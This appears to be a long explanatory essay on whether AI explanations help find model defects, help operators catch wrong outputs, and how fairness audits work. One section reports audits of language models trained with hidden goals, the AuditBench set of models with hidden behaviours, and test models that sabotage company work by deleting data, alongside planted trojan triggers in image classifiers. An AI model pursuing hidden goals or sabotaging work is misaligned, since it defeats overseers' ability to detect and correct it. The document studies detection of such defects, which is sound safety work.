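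In this case, an explanation revealed a fault that nobody suspected. The standard test had missed it because the test photographs had the same tags. Photographs from another source would probably have exposed it too. Lapuschkin and colleagues also automatically grouped heatmaps that looked alike. The groups showed that the neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added to make the images square, which the researchers had overlooked when they checked the heatmaps by eye.

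The heatmap may have contributed less to finding the defect than the cutting and pasting did. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. A faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Models trained on the first version learned to rely on the watermark, and their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where it was equally common on cats and dogs.

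But five attribution methods, including the one from the horse study with the same settings, highlighted the watermark regardless of which version a model had learned from. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the methods gave that area, while the model's training explained at most 3%. A developer who relied on the heatmaps alone would have suspected all three kinds of model, although only one had the defect. The horse finding still holds because moving the tag changed the model's answers. The heatmaps in that study also differed between the two classifiers, though these were quite different types of model.

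Testing on new data gave the first sign of a defect in a model that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. A model trained on two of them, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health, had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

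The researchers tested this suspicion by changing the training data rather than by explaining the model. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the AUC was about the same on X-rays from those hospitals (0.739) as on Indiana's (0.732). When the pneumonia rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the other hospital, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' X-rays but fell to 0.641 on Indiana's.

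The heatmaps in this study came from a separate network that Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. The heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Covering the token would not have removed the shortcut, because the heatmaps also showed that, on average, about 36 of the 49 regions in an X-ray from the National Institutes of Health were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

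In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of COVID-19 detector that other researchers had recently published. Its training images of infected patients came mostly from scientific publications and websites, while those of uninfected patients came from a single American hospital, so the detector could tell the groups apart by any difference between the sources instead of by signs of disease. On X-rays from Spain, the detector lost half of its predictive performance.

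The researchers used saliency maps only after that. The maps highlighted left and right markers, arrows and the edges of the images. To check the markers, the researchers swapped them between infected and uninfected patients' X-rays, and the predictions shifted more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The maps thus identified specific faults behind a general warning, which is useful to anyone repairing the training data.

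DeGrave and colleagues also found a reason not to rely only on tests at new hospitals. In both sets of images, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or back. If either is related to infection in both places, a detector can use it and still pass the test. Zech and colleagues describe a similar problem with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat them with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube instead. It could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who matter most.

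| Case | What raised the alarm | Would tests on new data have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma and pneumonia | A readable rule | Probably not |
| Tags on horse photographs | A heatmap | Probably, with photographs from another source |
| Padding on aeroplane photographs | Automatic grouping of heatmaps | Only if the new images had different padding |
| Pneumonia X-rays | A test at a new hospital | Yes |
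| COVID-19 X-rays | A test on X-rays from another country | Partly, because some shortcuts work in both places |

Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses "detectives", models that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a detective can tell infected patients' X-rays from the others, the data contain that shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* offers tools for similar checks. A year into the pandemic, a review found few X-ray and scan models fit for clinical use, and the paper calls shortcuts a major reason.

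### Planted shortcuts

Famous cases in which explanations exposed a defect can't show how often explanations work, because researchers seldom report cases in which the heatmaps looked fine but the model was faulty. To measure a success rate, researchers have to plant defects in models and test how often people find them using explanations.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three shortcuts in training images: a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background. They added one shortcut to every training image in one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted a model as faulty if more than 85% of its answers switched to the class trained with the shortcut,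 and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three shortcuts.

The researchers scored each heatmap by its similarity to an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. Faulty models' heatmaps scored between 0.47 and 0.88, depending on the method and the task. Sound models' heatmaps scored between 0.41 and 0.81 on images with the tag, although those models ignored it. Clark and colleagues later found similar results with watermarks. No attribution method reliably showed that a faulty model depended on the blurred background.

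They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
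|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts, such as stripes | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When participants had no warning, explanations lowered their median rating of a faulty model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, which is some help but not a rejection. Explanations that showed influential training images lowered the rating of the sound model just as much. Participants clearly rejected the faulty model only when they had a warning and saw scores for named concepts, a method that requires someone to choose the concepts in advance. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a visible shortcut that a developer already suspects.

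However, a developer who already suspects a tag can test for it directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such tests, and the researchers who ran the experiment used them to establish which models were faulty. The participants could not run such tests, so the experiment doesn't show how useful explanations are as a source of ideas for further testing.

Whether explanations can reveal shortcuts that the user doesn't know about is still disputed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations and argues that some may detect such shortcuts. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports more encouraging results with a method that estimates how much a model's prediction depends on an image and how much on the accompanying text. In tests on medical cases, planting a hospital mark shifted the model from 71.7% reliance on the text to 77.7% reliance on the image.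 The method flagged every case with a shortcut in the image and 73.8% of those with a shortcut in the text, with no false alarms. A looser threshold caught 81.0% of the text shortcuts but also flagged 4.4% to 6.7% of the cases without a shortcut.

The researchers calculated those rates from groups of 10 or 15 inputs, before removing cases in which the model had not followed the shortcut. The method also depends on a shift from one type of input to the other. In a model that reads only X-rays, a hospital mark would cause no such shift.

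### Planted triggers

Explanations might help the most with defects that stay hidden until an input missing from the test data appears, like the one Shakhovska and colleagues constructed. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 such defects in a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They used trojans, a technique from computer security in which a particular trigger produces a wrong answer. For each trigger, they changed the labels of at most about one in 1,500 training images.

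- **Patches:** a smiley emoji anywhere in the picture makes the model answer "bullfrog".
- **Styles:** giving the whole picture the texture of jaguar fur makes it answer "vizsla", a breed of dog.
- **Natural features:** a fork that happens to be in the picture makes it answer "cicada", though only about 31% of the time.

In a test of 16 attribution methods, most struggled to locate a trigger patch better than a simple edge detector, even though they were given images that already contained the patch, which a developer would not have. Feature synthesis did better, and it doesn't need such images because it generates new pictures or patches that push the model towards a chosen answer. If the pictures generated for "cicada" keep looking like forks, a developer may guess that the model wrongly associates forks with cicadas.

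Casper and colleagues surveyed 1,000 participants, in groups of 100, to test whether people could recognise the triggers from synthesised pictures. Each group saw pictures from one of nine synthesis methods, or from all nine together, and chose each trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single method, participants chose correctly 49% of the time. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, about 42% of the answers reflected recognition. No method worked for the style triggers. Combining all nine methods gave better results than any single method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

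*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to improve on earlier results, in which one entry beat the previous record. The organisers also planted four secret triggers, all natural features (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), and let entrants look for them by any means. Two of the five entries found all four, two found three, and one found only the spoon. Style triggers remained very hard to find.

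Both entries that found everything used methods that can compare the faulty model with a normal one. This comparison makes the search much easier, but a developer whose model has an accidental defect usually has no clean copy. A developer updating an older model could compare the two versions, but that would not expose a defect present in both.

The planted triggers are also easier to find than most accidental defects because models tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, according to the 2023 paper. Participants also had a list of eight possible faults that included the right one, which a developer wouldn't have. The experiments end once somebody names the trigger, so they don't show whether a repaired model would make fewer mistakes in use.

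### Looking inside language models

Developers of language models also look for unwanted behaviour that appears only in certain situations, such as pursuing an unintended goal. In a 2025 exercise at the AI company Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not.

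The result suggests that access helps, but it doesn't show that looking at the internals does, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which contained clues to the goal. A fairer test of interpretability would have given one team only the data and another both the data and the internals.

Anthropic later gave the same exercise to an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Techzine, a trade publication, reports that combining several agents' work raised the detection rate to as much as 42%.

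*AuditBench* (2026) is a larger test, with 56 language models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools. Some tools use only prompts and answers, while others examine the model's internals. The agent succeeded most often with tools that helped it write and send prompts. Tools that turned up relevant evidence did not always help, mainly because the agent used them too little, couldn't separate the useful evidence from the rest, or failed to turn it into a theory of what was wrong. Testing the tools without the agent would not have revealed these problems.

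Researchers have placed much of their hope for inspecting language models in sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal activity as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at once, and each is meant to stand for something a person can name. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the internal activity. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

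In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods achieved similar results to sparse autoencoders at spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data. This task is closer to finding defects, and sparse autoencoders had seemed promising for it. These findings are evidence against the idea that a list of readable features makes examining a model's internals more effective, but not against examining the internals at all, since linear probes do that too. However, someone must supply a probe with labelled examples of the problem, so it can detect a known problem such as harmful intent but would not have discovered the asthma rule.

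Developers could learn more about the value of these methods by testing their whole release process with planted defects. In 2026 Anthropic described such a test for a lighter version of the audit it runs before releasing a model. A human auditor, working with an AI agent, examines five models without knowing that three sabotage work inside the company, for example by deleting data, and two are sound. Because two models are sound, the test can reveal false alarms as well as missed defects. But the researchers did not train the sabotaging models to hide what they do, and five models are too few to estimate how often the audit would miss an accidental fault.

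## Do explanations help operators catch wrong outputs?

Any defect that developers miss before release becomes a problem for operators, such as loan officers and doctors. In theory, an operator who can see the reasons for an output will accept it when the reasons are good and reject it when they are bad. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call this appropriate reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is right and only then. Operators can fall short by accepting wrong outputs (overreliance) or rejecting right ones (underreliance). Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe overreliance as typically unintentional, so the harm it causes usually counts as an accident.

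An explanation can prevent accidents at this stage only if it helps operators catch a larger share of wrong outputs. Most studies instead report average accuracy, which can rise even when operators catch a smaller share of wrong outputs, if they also overturn fewer correct ones.

An explanation can make decisions more accurate overall while letting more of the system's errors reach applicants or patients. Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time, and operators catch half of its errors and overturn 20% of its correct outputs. Out of 100 decisions, 5 are uncaught errors and 18 are overturned correct outputs, so 23 are wrong. Suppose an explanation then only makes the system more persuasive, so that operators catch 30% of its errors and overturn 10% of its correct outputs. Uncaught errors rise from 5 to 7, but the total number of wrong decisions falls from 23 to 16.

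Some studies can't detect whether explanations help operators catch wrong outputs. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct.

### 240 people judging used-car prices

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured both rates. They asked 240 people, none of them professional dealers, whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from the language model GPT-5.1, and half of the participants also saw a written explanation. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. The last three rows of the table show the measured rates applied to 10,000 decisions.

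| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Wrong advice accepted, per 10,000 decisions | 1,500 | 1,558 |
| Right advice rejected, per 10,000 decisions | 2,258 | 1,905 |
| Total mistakes, per 10,000 decisions | 3,758 | 3,463 |

The explanations made people more accurate because they followed the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. People overrode wrong advice slightly less often, which could be chance because the difference was not statistically significant, but nothing suggests that they became better at spotting errors. At face value, the figures imply that explanations prevented about six rejections of correct advice for every additional piece of wrong advice that people accepted. That is worthwhile when buying a car, but not if accepting wrong advice does more than six times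 as much harm as rejecting correct advice, as it might in cancer screening.

Mishra and colleagues also tested another kind of transparency by showing some participants two further assessments, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. When the two agreed, participants who saw them overrode 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% among those who did not. The advice was 75% accurate whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no sign that it was right. Showing participants that the assessments disagreed hardly changed their decisions, although it could have served as a warning.

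Oversight did not improve accuracy in this experiment. Always following the AI's advice would have given the right answer for 75% of listings, but the most accurate group of participants, who saw both the explanations and the separate assessments, averaged 66.9%. When participants overrode the advice, the advice had been right about two thirds of the time.

### 457 clinicians and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations protect medical staff from a faulty model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory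 results and a chest X-ray.

The clinicians first judged two cases without AI, with 73.0% accuracy. They then judged six cases with AI estimates, three from an ordinary model and three from a model with a deliberate bias, such as giving a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Of the clinicians, 226 were randomly assigned to see a heatmap of the X-ray with each estimate, and 231 to see the estimate alone.

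| Change in accuracy from 73.0% | Estimate alone | Estimate and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not (the figures in the table are rounded). This difference was not significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the study can't rule out that heatmaps recovered more than half of the loss. But even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without any AI.

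The gain from the ordinary model was larger with explanations, although the confidence intervals for the two gains overlap a good deal. If all four estimates were exact, the model without heatmaps would do more harm than good once bias affected about 20% of cases, and the model with heatmaps once it affected about 33%. Explanations would then make the system somewhat safer, both by increasing the benefit of the ordinary model and by reducing the harm from the biased one.

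According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps made the fault visible by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who saw a bright patch over a bone had to work out that the model was using bone density as a sign of age, and that age was distorting its estimate. Even then, she would know only that the estimate was unreliable, and would still have to diagnose the patient herself.

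The result also gives little support to the assumption behind the US exemption for software that advises doctors, although Jabbour and colleagues did not test an exempt product.

### What the pooled experiments show

A single experiment can easily miss a small effect, so researchers have pooled the results of many experiments. They usually express the pooled result as a standardised difference, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In the used-car experiment, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was 11.5 percentage points, so a standardised difference of 0.1 would be a little over 1 percentage point.

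*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 11 comparisons of AI advice with and without explanations. The difference was 0.07 in favour of explanations, but the confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.30, which includes zero. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covered three times as many articles, with 7,706 participants. The difference was 0.09 and statistically significant. It was 0.05 and not significant in studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk, so weak methods have probably inflated the average. The effects of feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals did not differ significantly.

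Haag also compared people who had AI advice with explanations to people who had no help, and found a difference of 0.52. Most of the benefit therefore came from the advice itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons that showed the same pattern. Their accuracy on brain scans was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and heatmaps, and the last increase was not significant.

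*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. Whether the AI explained its outputs made no significant difference. It mattered much more whether the people or the AI were better at the task. In one set of experiments, people identified birds and spotted fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time. Their accuracy on birds rose from 81% alone to 90% with the AI. On hotel reviews it rose from 55% to 69%, which is still lower than if they had followed the AI every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

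The most favourable pooled result for explanations comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in which AI agents collected and analysed 420 papers on generative AI. Compared with working alone, people improved more with AI help in experiments where the AI gave explanations. But this finding comes from comparing different experiments, which may also have differed in their tasks or participants, and the researchers call it exploratory. People can also beat their unaided score simply by agreeing with a good system more often, as they did with used cars.

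None of these four analyses reports how often people caught wrong outputs. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured overreliance, underreliance or both. The studies tried various remedies, including explanations. Seven reported that people relied on the AI more appropriately as a result, five reported that people relied on it less appropriately, and six reported no explicit effect.

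Experiments that look at wrong outputs separately have mostly found that explanations do not help people catch them. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) found that people could to some extent tell right predictions from wrong ones, and that explanations did not significantly change this. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations written by language models on 320 people, who predicted whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Their accuracy stayed about the same with the explanations. They followed the AI more often, and their acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as their acceptance of right ones. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), explanations improved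 people's understanding of the system and their trust in it, which partly accounted for an increase in overreliance.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that these failures happen because people weigh the effort of checking an output against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, the explanation gives them no reason to check.

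A simplified version of this account gives a precise condition. Let e be the chance that the output is wrong, H what a mistake would cost the operator, k the cost of checking the output with the explanation, and r the cost of redoing the task without it. An operator who accepts an output unchecked expects to lose e × H. The explanation makes the difference between catching errors and missing them when

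k < e × H < r

If an operator expects to lose more time by accepting the model's output than by redoing the task, she would redo it even without an explanation. If she expects to lose less time than it takes to check the explanation, she won't read it carefully. Suppose a bad decision causes a loan officer an hour of trouble and the model is wrong 5% of the time, so she loses 3 minutes on average by accepting its output. She won't redo the assessment, which takes 20 minutes. She will use an explanation that she can check in 2 minutes but not one that takes 10. If the model improves and is wrong only 2% of the time, she loses 1.2 minutes on average by accepting its output, and she stops checking altogether. The applicant's loss affects her choice only as far as she cares about it or her employer holds her responsible.

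Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes. In their first experiment, 340 people had to pick the real exit from four, with suggestions that were right 80% of the time. Half also saw the suggested path highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could spot the mistake. The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest and hardest mazes, but not in the small or medium ones. In later experiments, overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them more money.

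These results suggest that explanations help people catch errors if they let people check an answer against the case itself with less effort than doing the task unaided, and if being right is worth that effort. The table applies these conditions to the experiments.

| Task | What the explanation showed | Was checking cheaper than redoing the task? | Did people catch more errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
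| Large mazes | The suggested path | Yes | Yes |
| Medium mazes | The suggested path | Probably | No |
| Small mazes | The suggested path | Hardly, because the task was easy | No |
| Respiratory failure | Where on the X-ray the model looked | No | No significant difference |
| Used-car prices | An argument for the verdict | No | No |
| Incomes and course results | An argument for the prediction | No | No |

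The medium mazes are the exception. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted an improvement there too, but the saving in effort may have been too small to produce one. A greater weakness is that only the maze experiments deliberately varied how much effort checking took. For the other tasks, the third column is a judgement made after the results were known, when it is easy to decide that an explanation that failed must have been hard to check.

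Mazes also suit explanations unusually well, because a path through a wall is plainly wrong. The researchers designed the explanations so that every wrong answer had a visible flaw, but a post-hoc explanation of a real model may not show one. A loan officer who reads that two missed payments added 17.5 points can look up whether the applicant missed them, but she can't look up whether 17.5 points is the right amount. If the account is right, explanations should therefore expose wrong facts more often than bad reasoning from correct facts.

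Some evidence from medicine is more encouraging. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which clinicians received both correct and incorrect recommendations, and explanations improved their overall performance. The measure counted both accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones, so the gain might have come mainly from accepting correct ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support.

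### Making people commit to an answer first

Designers can also try to make people think about the evidence before deferring to the AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats this as the main alternative to explaining the system. One technique, cognitive forcing, might make people wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the technique made people accept fewer wrong predictions but also fewer right ones. People did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a vendor that chose its interface by customer satisfaction could well reject the safest one.

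Asking people to answer before they see an AI's advice can make them rely on it too little instead of too much. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw AI advice that was right 86% of the time and could revise their answers. When they disagreed with the advice, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Their final accuracy was 53.9%, slightly below the 55.5% of people who had no AI. This design makes more sense for a doctor who is good at the task and for whom accepting a wrong output is worse than rejecting a correct one.

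### Does poor supervision make explanations necessary?

Some philosophers argue that a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanations. Alex John London holds that preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one can harm patients by leaving their diseases undiagnosed. Buijsman replies that outcomes depend on the decisions people make with the system, and that a more accurate system can lead to worse decisions. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those using an AI that was right 85% of the time made worse choices than those using one that was right 75% of the time. They also put in less effort, as the cost-of-checking account would predict. Buijsman adds that people need explanations to contest bad decisions and that developers may need them to make targeted repairs.

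The recruiters are good evidence that a system's accuracy doesn't reliably predict outcomes when people supervise it. That doesn't show that explanations would solve the problem, and Buijsman concedes that experiments with current explanation methods find little or no improvement. In these experiments, the explanations also didn't make people better at predicting what the model would do. In his view, this means the methods failed to make the models understandable, so we can learn little from the experiments about what real understanding would achieve.

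He cites a few successes besides the mazes. In a study by Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who got only answers relied on it more and kept relying on it when its accuracy dropped. As with the mazes, a reader can check an explanation of a puzzle step by step.

Buijsman's reply is a reason to develop better explanations, but a weaker reason to require explanations by law. A hospital that has to comply will use existing methods, which experiments have found inadequate. Buijsman himself doesn't want a strict requirement. He accepts that if an opaque system produces better results despite poor supervision, there is no outcome-based argument against using it.

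He would rather avoid systems that in effect make the decision and leave a person to check it. People could instead use AI in supporting roles and explain the final decision without referring to the model. For example, a lender's software might look for missing documents while an officer judges the application. Some evidence supports dividing work this way. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and the average gain across them was not statistically significant. In the larger 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, though this comparison too was exploratory.

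### From online tasks to a busy hospital

Explanations could be more or less useful to real operators than to people in experiments. A doctor responsible for a patient has more to lose from a mistake than someone reading a written case, so H is larger and checking is more worthwhile. But she may also have other patients waiting, which makes it harder to spare time for checking. *MDEF-AI* lists time pressure and high system accuracy among the main causes of automation bias in medicine. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports particular concern about deference to black-box systems under heavy workloads. Explanations are poorly suited to that problem because they take time to read.

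Experiments often ensure that participants take time to read. Mishra and colleagues made people look at each listing for at least 20 seconds. Marusich and colleagues displayed explanations word by word to discourage skimming, and told participants after each decision whether they had been right. A loan officer can click through immediately, and may not learn for years whether a borrower will default. Participants also tend to know less than real operators. They were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

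Expertise only partly protects operators from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The experiment did not test explanations, but it suggests how strong an effect they would have to overcome.

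Wrong outputs are also much more common in these experiments than they should be in a system fit for use. The AI was wrong for a fifth of the mazes, a quarter of the car listings and nearly a third of the later mammograms. Operators who see an error once a week may be less alert than people who see one every few minutes. If so, the experiments overstate the share of errors that people catch at work.

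Working conditions can also change the model's input. In a live test described in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and the operators' biopsy decisions were no better with the AI (69.2%) than without it (69.8%). Five patients are too few to generalise from, but experiments that give everyone the same carefully chosen images can't detect this variation between operators.

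The same review recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, which would show how often clinicians change a right answer after seeing the AI's result. A hospital could do this with and without explanations, but to detect an increase from 40% to 50% in the share of wrong outputs that clinicians catch, it would need about 385 wrong outputs in each group by the usual statistical standards. If the system were wrong 2% of the time, each group would need more than 19,000 cases.

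## How is fairness tested, and how far can the tests be trusted?

An operator who handles one case at a time can't see whether a system treats groups differently. To find out, an auditor has to compare the system's decisions across many people and choose a measure of fairness, and whether the system passes can depend on which measure the auditor chooses.

### Why both sides in the COMPAS dispute were right

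ProPublica said COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white ones. It also said that, among defendants who reoffended, the program had labeled black defendants low-risk only about half as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the program, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity.

Both claims were true. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that one led to the other. Her proof uses four quantities for each group:

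- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. Predictive parity means that it is equal across groups.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program does not flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the program flags anyway.

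These are always related by

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting correct and wrong flags. The program correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one, so multiplying these two quantities gives the share of the group that is wrongly flagged. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

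If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. The table shows this for two invented groups of 100 people.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| FNR | 20% | 20% |
| FPR | 20% (10 of 50) | 5% (4 of 80) |

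In the Broward County data, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones, so COMPAS could not have had both equal error rates and equal PPV (the share of flagged defendants who reoffend) for the two groups. Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates while keeping PPV equal would require the program to miss about 70% of black defendants who reoffend. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let PPV differ. By her formula, if 59% of flagged white defendants reoffend, as in these data, equal error rates would require about 70% of flagged black defendants to do so.

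*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar theorem for systems that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no flags. The theorem concerns three conditions. The probabilities must be accurate within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend. The average score of people who reoffend must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of those who don't. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or both groups reoffend at the same rate, and they can nearly hold only if one of those is nearly true. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, including a judge's intuition.

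The conflict also appears in practice. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) describes models trained to give two groups the same distribution of scores. The training brought the groups' rates of favourable decisions to within 1 to 5 percentage points of each other but widened the gap in PPV on four of five data sets, from 27 to 63 points on one of them.

A failed fairness test therefore does not by itself show that a system is defective, and a developer who can choose the measure can often find one that the system passes. An auditor needs all four quantities for each group to tell whether a system predicts worse for one of them. Arrest records limit the accuracy of even these quantities, because they miss many offenders. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

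### How a harmful hiring tool can pass an audit

The bias audits that New York City requires for hiring tools use a simpler measure, the impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which just meets the rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

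Suppose that half the applicants in each group are qualified and that the tool made these choices:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 50 | 20 |
| Unqualified but selected | 0 | 20 |
| Qualified but rejected | 0 | 30 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 50 | 30 |
| Share of qualified applicants rejected | 0% | 60% |

The tool makes no mistakes with men, but it does no better than chance with women, because it selects 40% of them whether or not they are qualified. The employer could raise the ratio to 1 by advancing ten more unqualified women, without advancing any of the 30 qualified women the tool rejected. A tool that makes no mistakes can also fail the ratio test. If 50 men and 30 women were qualified and the tool selected exactly those 80 people, the ratio would be 0.6.

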